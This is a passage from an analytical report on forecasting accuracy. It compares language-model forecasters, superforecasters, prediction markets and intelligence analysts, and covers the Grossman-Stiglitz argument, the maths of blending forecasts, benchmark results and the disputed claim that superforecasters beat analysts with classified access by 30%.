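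Wang, Wang and Deng also point out, citing Paleka and colleagues, that any fixed set of past questions eventually stops being a valid test of new models, because the outcomes enter their training data. Live tests avoid this problem but are slow, so the autumn evidence on FutureEval covers systems built in the spring or summer.

### A prediction from 2025

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argued that chance causes much of the error in these forecasts and that skilled people are already close to the limit of possible accuracy.

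The prediction has held so far. No live test has shown a clear AI lead over a team of selected human forecasters. The programs' score was slightly negative in both 2026 seasons of FutureEval, and the institute's July results fit parity better than an AI lead. Alexander's statement that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance is right about "equal", but the evidence for "beat" comes mainly from rankings, where luck plays a larger part.

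A prediction that people would keep a comfortable lead would be harder to defend, because the programs went from 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025 to about one point behind the following spring. The word "meaningfully" also makes the prediction hard to settle, since even someone who knew the future results would have to ask how large a lead counts and over how many questions.

Future results will be evidence about the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave. If superforecasters already extract nearly everything from the public record, even a much stronger model can improve on their scores only slightly, and progress should flatten just above the human level. If systems instead win by a wide margin on the same questions, superforecasters must have been missing a good deal of public information. The errors in FABench suggest that systems still have some room to improve, but without human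 forecasts on those questions, we can't tell whether people would have made the same mistakes.

Matching superforecasters is also of little use on questions they forecast badly. According to Alexander, both people and AI systems have underestimated the pace of AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. A single miss at 5% would mean little, but he describes repeated errors in the same direction. He also reports that, about a year ago, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, so the parity found here may not extend to them.

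### What the superforecasters didn't know either

Superforecasters and Pros work mainly from public information, as the systems do, so equal scores mean that people and systems use it equally well. The scores don't show how much better someone with private information could have done.

One of FutureEval's spring questions was whether OpenAI would file the first document for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. If the news supported a probability of 0.2, and both the programs and the Pros gave that forecast, each would expect a Brier score of 0.16. A lawyer working on the filing might have known enough to say 0.95 in the one case in five where the company was ready and 0.01 otherwise, for an expected score of about 0.02. The programs and the Pros would tie, but both would expect a much worse score than the lawyer.

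The question in this example is real, but the rest is invented. The insider's advantage would be much smaller on other questions. For example, nobody at Metaculus or an oil company could have known what petrol would cost in April, though people at the oil company might have predicted it slightly better than the public. The tournaments include both questions where insiders have a large advantage and questions where they have a small one, but no insiders take part, so we can't tell the two kinds apart from the scores.

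Superforecasters have tacit knowledge, gained from experience, of how things usually turn out, and it isn't on any web page. De Neufville now thinks this knowledge matters less than he did when he expected language models to struggle without it. He reasons that people often use judgment as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, and a machine can do the analysis. The 2026 results support that view for the questions in these tournaments, where models can use thousands of pages of news and past cases in place of experience.

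A buyer at a pump maker can sense that a foundry is about to be late after years of dealing with it. No superforecaster has this knowledge, so a language model can match all of them without having any substitute for it.

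## Do language models know anything that the market price does not?

A prediction market's price can reflect unpublished facts that superforecasters, who work mainly from the public record, don't have. On the evidence so far, most models forecast worse than the price, even when given a recent price. But a model that is less accurate than the price can still improve it, mainly on markets where few people trade.

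### Why a price can't contain everything

In 1980 the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed why a market price can't reflect everything that people could find out. If it did, someone who read the price for free would know as much as someone who had paid for research. Nobody would then pay for research, and the price would have no information to reflect. But if nobody did any research, the first person to do some could profit from it. Their paper, *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, concludes that markets settle between these extremes. Prices reveal part of what researchers know and leave enough error for them to earn back the cost of their research.

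In their model, some traders pay a cost c for a signal about what an asset will return. The others only watch the price, which is an imperfect guide because it also moves with random changes in supply. More traders buy the signal until both groups are equally well off, and at that point

V(price) = V(signal) × e^(2ac)

Here V(price) is the variance in the return faced by someone who knows only the price, V(signal) is the variance for someone with the signal, and a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. If ac is 0.05, people who rely on the price face about 10.5% more variance than those with the signal. The gap shrinks towards zero as the signal gets cheaper. The formula holds when some traders buy the signal and others don't. If the signal costs too much, nobody buys it and the price reflects none of it.

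Suppose a prediction market contract that pays one dollar trades at 60 cents, and $2,000 of research would show that the true probability is 0.7. A trader who can buy 10,000 contracts before the price moves expects to make $1,000, so the research isn't worth doing and the error stays. On a market ten times as large, the expected profit is $10,000, and somebody will probably do the research. If a language model could do it for $5, correcting the price would be worthwhile on the small market too. But once many traders used such models, the price would already include whatever the models could find, so one more model would add nothing.

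Researchers also need less informed people to trade against. *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that Theis Ingerslev Jensen and colleagues found that about 3% of traders produce the market's accuracy while the majority fund it. The less informed traders may not be interested in the questions that matter to a company. Roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting, according to Asterisk (2026), so a question about tariffs may attract few informed traders even on a busy exchange.

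### How accurate prices are

Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University collected 1,014,122 forecasts made over ten years on Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. PNAS published the study in 2026, and the preprint is titled *The knowability of the future*. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, according to the abstract quoted in the economist Alex Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). This held across platforms and in many of the twelve subject areas.

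The NEWSru.co.il news report *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) adds that the forecasts were already calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mainly because participants got better at separating events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The platforms also consistently gave probabilities that were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. Anyone can correct for a known bias like this without knowing anything about the particular event.

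But a forecaster who always predicts the average rate is also calibrated, so Gilead's result doesn't rule out that a model or an insider could add a lot.

A dispute about prediction markets in the 2024 US election stems from the difference between calibration and accuracy. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that Vanderbilt University researchers scored every political market on Kalshi, PredictIt and Polymarket over the last five weeks of the campaign, using the Brier score and a similar measure, and questioned the markets' accuracy. Kalshi's head of media relations replied that calibration is the right test, but calibration doesn't show how much information the prices contained.

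Prices in weather markets can be both biased and informative. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) cites earlier work by Akey and colleagues that found especially large bias in Polymarket's weather markets, and notes that opposite errors on unlikely outcomes and favourites can cancel out in an overall calibration curve. But Crosier found that Kalshi's temperature prices beat the best single public forecast in six of seven US cities. From one update to the next, that forecast moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it, so traders usually had the information first.

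On economic data, market prices are about as accurate as professional forecasts. Fortune (2026) describes a working paper in which Kalshi's errors on inflation and unemployment were almost the same as those of Bloomberg's consensus forecast. Kalshi claims in its own study that its inflation errors were 40.1% lower than the consensus, but the company has an interest in that result.

### The score for copying the price

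On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, so they can get a respectable score by copying it. *The copier line*, an analysis published in August 2026, calculated that score. The right-hand column converts each index value to a Brier score.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 | 0.235 |
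| The same models, with the price | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| A copy of the price shown | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 | 0.055 |

Without the price, the benchmark's own models did little better than answering 0.5 every time. Having the price improved their scores in 29 of 30 runs, but on average they would have done better still by submitting it unchanged. These models lack the research tools that specialised systems use, so the score of 51.5 is not a fair estimate of what a system with good search would achieve.

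Even without search, language models have some information about many events. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of Polymarket questions. On events after their training data ended, four Claude models scored 0.183 to 0.192 (lower is better), against about 0.216 for always forecasting the overall rate. The gain was small, and the study didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices.

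*The copier line* also tested every ForecastBench entrant with at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these 527 entrants, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. Two scored significantly better, but none did after a correction for the number of tests. About 90 entrants might have been only as accurate as the market, and each of those had a 2.5% chance of seeming to beat it, so about two such results would be expected by luck.

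Those two were Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median. Tested individually, each beat the market by a margin that luck would rarely produce (0.4% of the time for Cassi and 1.7% for the superforecasters). *The copier line* defends testing them individually because both had been at the centre of public debate before the analysis. This is only partly convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out the system for its high ranking on much the same data. That objection does not apply to the superforecasters, but their lead comes from only 57 questions, on which they scored 0.083 and the market 0.100.

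The count of 442 also overstates how badly entrants did against the price they saw, because the analysis compared them with the price on the day their forecasts were due, which was ten days newer. Over 3,175 questions, the newer price scored 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so some entrants may have lost to the newer price but not to the older one. Still, 204 of the 273 entries on the public table scored no better than a copy of the older price. Half the market questions also had prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, which left little room for improvement.

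Some entrants may have copied the market price. One leading entrant put 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of it, though a system could also get that close by reading the same news as the traders. The superforecasters had the price too, and one of them wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right.

### How a worse forecaster can improve a better one

A company that already has a market price needs to know whether a model would improve that price, even if the model could not replace it. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) calls the improvement from replacing an existing forecast the model's replacement advantage, and the improvement from blending the two its combination value.

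Let g be the price, f the model's forecast and y the outcome, 1 or 0. The model's disagreement with the price is d = f − g, and the price's error is e = g − y. A blend moves the price a fraction λ of the way towards the model, to g + λd. The blend's error is therefore e + λd, and its expected Brier score is

E[(e + λd)²] = E[e²] + 2λE[de] + λ²E[d²]

The term E[e²] is the price's own Brier score. The other two terms form a parabola in λ, whose lowest point is at

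λ* = −E[de] / E[d²]

At that weight, the two terms add up to −E[de]²/E[d²], so the blend beats the price by E[de]²/E[d²].

The gain depends on whether the model tends to disagree with the price in the right direction. Where the price is too high, e is positive on average, and a useful model forecasts below the price, so d and de are both negative. If the disagreements are unrelated to the price's errors, E[de] is zero and the best weight is zero, however far apart the two forecasts are.

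Suppose the price is 0.6 for every event in a set. Half the events have a true chance of 0.7 and half of 0.5, but traders can't tell them apart. A model can, but it exaggerates the difference, forecasting 0.9 for the first group and 0.3 for the second.

| | Events with a 0.7 chance | Events with a 0.5 chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Model | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
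| Price moved a third of the way to the model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

Here E[de] is −0.03 and E[d²] is 0.09, so the best weight is one third and the gain is 0.01. The model is clearly worse than the price, but blending the two gives every event its true probability.

A model beats the price on its own only if λ*, its best weight, is above one half. Using the model alone means setting λ to 1, and using the price alone means setting it to 0. The parabola is symmetric about λ*, so whichever of these is nearer to λ* scores better. A model whose best weight is between 0 and 0.5 therefore forecasts worse than the price, but combining the two still gives a better forecast than the price alone.

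Combining a model's forecast with the market price can improve accuracy even if the model has no information the traders lack. If prices are too extreme, a program that answers 0.5 to every question will earn a positive weight, because it pulls the prices in the right direction. Tiwari and colleagues therefore first recalibrated the existing forecasts on earlier outcomes and counted only the improvement beyond that.

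### Where blending helped

One test of blending language models' forecasts with existing ones used 4,974 resolved yes/no questions. The existing forecasts came from prediction markets, crowds of forecasters and, for 520 questions about data series, statistical models. Four open models, two from OpenAI and two from Meta, received each question with its rules and date, but no news or price. The best model's error was 0.0946, 24.94% higher than the existing forecasts' 0.0757. Blending still reduced the existing forecasts' error by 3.35% (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%), to 0.0732.

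Tiwari and colleagues got the 3.35% from a blend of all four models rather than the one-model formula. They let the weights differ between sources, estimated them only from questions that had already resolved, and recalibrated the result. About a fifth of the fitted weights were negative, so the blend moved away from the forecasts with those weights.

The gains differed widely between sources.

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Existing forecast's score | Blend's score | Reduction in error |
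|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
| INFER, a forecasting crowd | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Statistical models, US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 | 4.7% |
| Statistical models, Yahoo Finance data | 95 | 0.2418 | 0.2415 | 0.1% |

On Polymarket, where traders bet real money, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. Manifold's users bet play money, so they have less reason to spend time correcting a price. On the Yahoo Finance questions, the statistical models and the blend both did hardly better than chance.

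The results varied with participation in the same way. Tiwari and colleagues sorted 4,454 market and crowd questions into four equal groups by number of participants or trading volume. The models' combined weight in the blend was 0.20 in the quietest group and 0.03 in the busiest. In a separate test on later questions, blending improved the score by 0.0020 in the quietest group and by 0.0001 in the busiest, where the interval included zero. One would expect this pattern from Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, because traders earn least from research on quiet markets. But busy questions may differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the data don't show that participation caused the difference.

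These weights produce different forecasts when the model and the market disagree. Suppose the market price is 0.95 and the model forecasts 0.85. Giving the model a weight of 0.03 produces a blend of 0.947, almost the same as the price. A weight of 0.20 produces 0.93, which raises the estimated chance of the event not happening from 5% to 7%.

Showing the models the price improved their Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098, but it cut their combination value by about half, from 0.0015 to 0.0007, because their forecasts moved towards the price. A firm that wants a second opinion should therefore get the model's forecast before the model sees the price. This is difficult if the system has web search, since it may well find the price by itself.

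The study's main weakness is that the models forecast events that had already happened. According to the published cutoffs, their training data ended at least 31 days before each forecast date, but if they remembered even a few outcomes, that would look like a gain from combining forecasts. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the gain was 0.0023, about the same as before, but the interval included zero. The models were also small or old by late-2026 standards and had no search. A current system might add more, but the study did not test one.

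### Early and late in a market's life

A price also contains more information at some times than at others. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and closing. The models could search for web pages from before each forecast date but didn't see the price. The paper's measure is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's. A positive value means the model beat the price, and −0.5 means its Brier score was 50% higher than the market's.

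| Model, with web search | Just after opening | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | Just before closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 |
| Kimi-k2.5 | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 |

Four of the ten models beat the price just after markets opened, and none did just before they closed. Lee and colleagues suggest that few people have traded when a market opens, so a model can find public facts that the price doesn't yet reflect. Later, the price reflects more trades and news. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a study of the Prophet Arena forecasting test, also found that markets absorb breaking news faster than models as an event approaches.

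The figures near closing make the models look worse than they were in absolute terms. By then a price is usually close to the answer, so its Brier score is small. If the price scored 0.02 and a model 0.036, the measure would be −0.8, though the scores would differ by only 0.016.

The models did best when the market price was between 0.4 and 0.6. In that range, seven of the ten beat the market, and Claude Opus 4.5 had 30% less error than the market. When the price was within 0.1 of 0 or 1, all ten did much worse. When Claude's forecast differed from the price by more than 0.20, Claude was right in 81% of the 68 cases in the middle range, but in only 20% of the 81 cases where the price was near 0 or 1. A model that disagrees with a price near 0 or 1 is usually wrong, perhaps because it has missed something that traders have already seen.

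All ten models did worse than the market price on politics and financial markets, while Claude beat it on sports and economic data. Lee and colleagues think that political and financial questions may depend more on information hard to find on the public web. On politics, GPT-5.2 almost matched the market without web search, but had 48% more error with it.

*TimeSeek* gives no confidence intervals, and its comparisons come from small groups. The 68 undecided cases include repeated forecasts of the same markets, so they amount to fewer than 68 independent tests. The markets had also closed before the test, so web pages could have leaked the answers, which would help a model most where the price was near 0.5. Leakage can't have been widespread, though, because the models did badly just before closing.

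### From a better forecast to a profit

A trader who relies on a model has to beat the price by more than the cost of trading. The gain from blending, E[de]²/E[d²], equals λ*²E[d²], the average squared distance that the best blend moves the price. The square root of the gain is therefore the typical size of the model's correction. Tiwari and colleagues' Polymarket gain of 0.0004 implies a typical correction of roughly two cents on a one-dollar contract, which fees and the gap between buying and selling prices could easily use up.

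On Manifold the same calculation gives about six percentage points, but nobody can make money there because the currency is play money. Profits are also limited in real-money markets with little trading, because a trader who spots a large error may find only a few contracts for sale. A company that wants a better probability can use the whole correction without buying anything.

Few public tests have put real money behind language models. In late 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency contracts in a contest called Alpha Arena, and four of the six lost money in a little over two weeks. One short contest is little evidence for or against skill, and trading cryptocurrencies differs from forecasting events whose outcomes are decided by written rules.

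A firm's statement that its models trade at a profit is weak evidence unless the firm also publishes its losing accounts. Suppose 1,000 programs with no skill each place 100 bets at 50 cents on events that have a 50% chance of happening. About 28 will win 60 or more bets and show a return of at least 20% before fees. A firm could accurately report the returns on those 28 accounts and omit the other 972.

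### The Federal Reserve test

Decisions by the US Federal Reserve are a hard case for a model, because many people trade on them and nearly all the relevant evidence is public. In July 2026, the Financial Times tested an AI system on past decisions and compared it with both the market and superforecasters. According to *The copier line*, which relies partly on a summary by Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, and the newspaper concluded that the AI lacked the judgment to spot where the market was wrong.

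The system had used market trackers, which report the probabilities that prices imply. A system that copied those probabilities would tie with the market. In the blending formula, d would be zero on every question, so no weight would improve on the market price. The tie therefore doesn't show that the AI could match the market by reading speeches and inflation figures, and it gives a bank that already watches the market no reason to buy the AI's forecast.

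Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reports that superforecasters beat Polymarket on central bank decisions, with an average score of 0.102 against 0.126 (lower is better). Good Judgment sells these forecasts, and Polymarket did not cover every bank's meetings evenly. But superforecasters have no inside knowledge of central banks, so if the result holds up, Polymarket's traders were failing to use some public information. A language model could in principle find that information too.

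Sometimes the market price leaves a language model little room for improvement. If a contract on a rise in US interest rates trades at 95 cents and the price is well calibrated, even someone who knew the decision could improve the expected Brier score by only 0.0475. A model using the same speeches and statistics as the traders would probably improve it by much less.

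## Do secret intelligence and specialist expertise make forecasts more accurate?

Superforecasters beat Polymarket on interest rates without inside knowledge of central banks. The often repeated claim that they also did about 30% better than US intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts goes beyond the original result, which came from a narrower comparison. If the claim were true, it would suggest that private information adds little to a forecast, even for agencies whose job is to collect it.

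### Where the 30% came from

In his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed*, published on 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote that a participant in the Good Judgment Project had told him the project's top forecasters did about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to secret data. Ignatius used this to argue that the National Security Agency was collecting too much.

Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, said the project had beaten a prediction market inside the intelligence community by 25 or 30%, so the comparison was with a market price, not the average analyst. Superforecasters also beat the project's own public market, where traders needed no security clearance, by about the same margin. This suggests that the analysts' market may have lost because of how it worked and who used it, not because its traders' secret information was useless.

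That internal market ran on a classified network from 2010 until its funding expired in 2020. It attracted about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest, according to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz's *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022).

The main study is a 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, Hartman, Comstock and Baumgarten. Goldstein managed the tournament for IARPA. They used 139 questions that ran on both platforms between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The table gives their results as reported by Leech and Yagudin (2022) in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a critical review of the evidence. Scores are Brier scores on the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, averaged over the days each question was open.

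| Source of the forecast | Access to secrets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence community's market | Yes | 0.23 |
| Good Judgment's best method of combining forecasts | No | 0.15 |
| Good Judgment's own market | No | About level with the analysts' market |
| Plain average of Good Judgment's forecasters | No | Notably worse than the analysts' market |

The best method beat the analysts' market by 34.7%. It drew on thousands of ordinary participants as well as a few dozen superforecasters, and Goldstein and his co-authors had no separate score for the superforecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) still cited Goldstein's paper as showing that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, had already corrected the record in 2022 and admitted that imprecise wording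 on the company's website had added to the confusion. They also noted that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius wrote, so he may have seen earlier data.

In the tournament's next year, a market of only superforecasters did about as well as the best method. Superforecasters would therefore probably have beaten the analysts' market too, but this inference combines results from two different years.

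The study has two statistical weaknesses. Goldstein and his co-authors picked the best method after seeing the results, which favours Good Judgment, but this probably matters little because they reported that several of its other methods were within 2%. The scoring rule is a bigger worry. A question such as "Will X happen by June?" closes early only if X happens. The score is an average over the days the question was open, so each day's forecast counts for more when the answer is yes. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening and would happen halfway through the period. On the first day, she gets the best expected score by forecasting 0.67, not 0.5. Good Judgment's forecasters earned their scores under this rule and the analysts did not, so part of the gap may reflect the scoring.

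### Why outsiders might have won

How forecasts are combined explains at least part of the result. Good Judgment's forecasters were less accurate than the analysts' market when the researchers took a plain average of their forecasts, but more accurate when the researchers used the best method. That method gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0 or 1.

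This last step can recover dispersed knowledge. Suppose three people start at 0.5 and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that justifies 0.7. Their average is 0.7, but someone who had all three pieces should say about 0.93, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. Pushing the average upwards compensates for nobody having all the evidence. Tetlock said the step hardly helps superforecasters, who have already shared what they know.

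Leech and Yagudin think the same method might have closed much of the gap if applied to the analysts' forecasts. No one has published a test of this, and research on markets and polls gives mixed support. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade in markets or to state probabilities directly. Market prices beat the plain average of the stated probabilities, but weighted and adjusted team forecasts beat the market. When Atanasov and colleagues compared a newer kind of market with team forecasts, however, the two were statistically tied. Picking people with good records mattered much more than choosing between markets and team forecasts, even though the ordinary crowds were three times as large. Good Judgment's best method combined a formula with a preference for strong forecasters, so we can't tell from its 34.7% lead how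 much each contributed.

The tie between the two markets is the best evidence about the value of classified information, because both used the same type of market but only one had traders with classified access. The information may still have helped, since other differences between the markets could have cancelled out its value. For example, if classified reports improved the analysts' score by 0.02 but having fewer active traders worsened it by 0.02, the markets would tie.

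Three things may have handicapped the classified market. Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a white paper on government forecasting, noted in a comment on Leech and Yagudin's review that only people with clearance can trade on a classified market, which makes good liquidity hard to achieve. Analysts could also choose questions far from their speciality, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might forecast the rouble. They may also have given secret information too much weight because it was secret, a habit psychologists call the secrecy heuristic.

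The effect of incentives on accuracy is harder to assess because no one varied the analysts' incentives. Tetlock said that the project couldn't pay anyone for accuracy, and superforecasters received the same as everyone else. They competed for status instead. Analysts traded for points, and some may have treated the market as a break from work. When Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals about why the agencies made so little use of crowd forecasts, 60% raised bureaucratic politics, which included a lack of professional reasons to take part. This better explains why agencies ignored the market than how accurate the market was.

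Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that the intelligence community's internal prediction market was more accurate than its conventional intelligence reports, a comparison in which both sides had similar access to intelligence. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five analysts who hadn't written them first stated their own probabilities and then estimated what the reports implied. Reading the reports did not, on average, make the analysts more accurate.

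Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, considers the comparison inconclusive. The five readers' accuracy on their own forecasts correlated at 0.98 with the accuracy of the forecasts they attributed to the reports, which suggests the study measured the readers' judgment as much as the reports' content. Five readers are too few to settle the matter, but the objection is serious because a report's apparent accuracy could depend on who read it.

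### Questions that outsiders can answer

The choice of questions may also have reduced the value of secret intelligence, which is most useful on questions that a public tournament has to leave out. Organisers choose events that will become public, so that everyone can agree on the outcome. They can ask whether a country will test a nuclear weapon by June. Whether the country has a second, hidden enrichment plant may matter more to a government, but that question can't be scored if the plant stays hidden.

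Secret intelligence may not help with some of the remaining questions either. Tetlock gave the example of whether Swiss or French investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some participants treated this as a question about whether Israel had killed him. The best superforecasters listed the ways polonium could have got there and gave a higher probability, and the investigators did find it. An intelligence file on Israeli operations would have covered only one of those ways.

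A test can miss the value of secret intelligence if it matters on only a few of the questions. Suppose classified reports improve the Brier score by 0.10 on one question in ten and make no difference on the others, so the average improvement is 0.01. If the gap between two forecasters' scores typically varies by 0.15 between questions, a study with 139 questions would have a standard error of about 0.013 and would probably not detect the improvement. But a forecaster who had to answer only the kind of question where the reports help would gain a great deal from them.

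This could be fixed by asking analysts, before the outcomes are known, which questions their secret sources are relevant to, and then scoring those questions separately. Outsiders can't do this afterwards, because much of the information about the internal market is still classified. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know which 139 of the 161 questions that year were on both platforms.

Selection can also happen after a question is published. In 2026 Metaculus cancelled a question about whether US regulators would approve a large merger after a donation linked to the president. It did so partly because the answer depended on unpublished information about when the agencies had been involved. That was sensible for a public platform, but it removed a question on which insiders would have had an advantage.

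### Do specialists beat generalists?

Specialists can know a subject thoroughly without having secret information. The main experiment in Tetlock's 2005 study of experts compared PhD-level experts working in their own area with PhD-level experts working outside theirs, according to Leech's comment on the review he wrote with Yagudin. The study is often remembered as showing that skilled generalists match specialists, but nobody had yet identified superforecasters when it was done.

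Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few direct comparisons of forecasters with experts. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. In an unpublished study, a crowd of forecasters outperformed a crowd of experts by about 3%. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?*, from the think tank IFP, is more favourable to generalists, concluding that they can outperform experts, but agrees that the size of the advantage and the subjects where it holds need more research.

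The Forecasting Research Institute has since published a larger comparison. In a 2022 tournament, it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

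Experts and superforecasters tied overall, but which group did better varied by subject. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. Superforecasters were closer on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Their median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more.

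In both fields, the experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, where progress was unusually fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow. Four related outcomes aren't enough to tell whether they did better on AI because they knew the field or because they were optimistic about technology in general.

Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat the simple rules of assuming no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the gap between experts and superforecasters, but even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving figures, which suit simple rules, so expertise may have had little room to improve accuracy on this set.

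### Political scientists, a crowd and three AI systems

Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a July survey of 568 political scientists on the state of US democracy. The survey included six forecasting questions from a Metaculus tournament, such as whether the government would suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Bright Line Watch compared the political scientists' answers with Metaculus's crowd forecasts and with forecasts from language-model systems from the companies Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch.

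The political scientists' past forecasts had been too pessimistic, so Bright Line Watch adjusted the new ones to match how often bad events had happened. The adjusted expert forecast was a 14% chance that two or more losing candidates for governor or senator would refuse to concede in 2026, compared with 17% for the crowd and 26% to 42% for the AI systems. The crowd forecast a 45% chance that an official would order federal law enforcement to ignore a court order in 2027–2028, while the adjusted expert forecast and those of the AI systems were between 11% and 24%. All the forecasts for the suspension of habeas corpus in 2027–2028 were between 4% and 11%.

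The first set of questions runs until 31 December 2026 and the second until the end of 2028, so nobody can yet say which group was more accurate overall. Mantic's forecasts date from 16 June and the crowd's from 11 August, so the crowd had eight more weeks of news (Bright Line Watch, *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales*, 2026).

The comparison is more informative about how well forecasters search the public record. Experts didn't answer the questions in this table, which cover 2025–2026.

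| Had this already happened? | Crowd | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Bright Line Watch's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A senior military leader joined an election campaign | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| A firm won a $100 million benefit after a $1 million payment to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
| A state lost its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Evidence not sufficient |

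In the first case, Preseen and FutureSearch found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, had filed in January 2026 to run for Congress. The filing was public, but the crowd's forecast was only 7%. In the second, FutureSearch cited a government contract awarded to the GEO Group after the company had donated $1 million to a political group linked to Trump. Metaculus resolved both questions as Yes. The same systems also gave very high probabilities in other cases where Bright Line Watch did not accept their reading of the rules, so a probability near 100% meant only that a system had found an event that qualified under its own reading.

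These disagreements largely explain why the correlation between the crowd's forecasts and the median AI forecast was only 0.30 for 2025–2026. It was 0.88 for 2027–2028, which had not yet begun. Excluding events that had already occurred in 2025–2026 lowered the later figure to 0.65, so part of the stronger agreement came from both the crowd and the AI models forecasting that recent events would happen again.

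Political scientists aren't insiders either. One of the six questions asked whether the Justice Department would announce an investigation or prosecution of a prominent opposition politician in 2027–2028, and the forecasts ranged from 46% to 61%. Specialists know how such cases have gone before, but Bright Line Watch didn't survey prosecutors, who would know much more about a case they were preparing.

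### From states to a single organisation

No study has shown that specialists or analysts with secret intelligence forecast clearly better than skilled outsiders on questions about states and politics that the public record can settle. The evidence so far suggests that a government would get more accurate forecasts by combining many of them and giving more weight to people with good track records than by relying on clearance or credentials alone. But the evidence on classified access is thin, because it comes mainly from one year of questions and a prediction market whose participants may have had little reason to take it seriously.

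Private information can add much more to forecasts about a pump maker's castings than to forecasts about oil prices or foreign leaders. Journalists, diplomats and traders follow those subjects every day, so much of what insiders know reaches the public in some form, whereas hardly anyone reports on a foundry.

An intelligence analyst also has less direct access to the facts than the foundry's manager. The analyst sees fragments of another government's plans, which that government may be hiding or may not have settled, while the manager can go and look at the furnace. To include equally well-informed people in the geopolitical tests, the organisers would have had to recruit members of the foreign governments concerned.

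A firm also doesn't choose its questions to suit outsiders, as a tournament does. It has to ask about whatever its decisions depend on.

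## What do company insiders and informed traders know that outsiders cannot work out?

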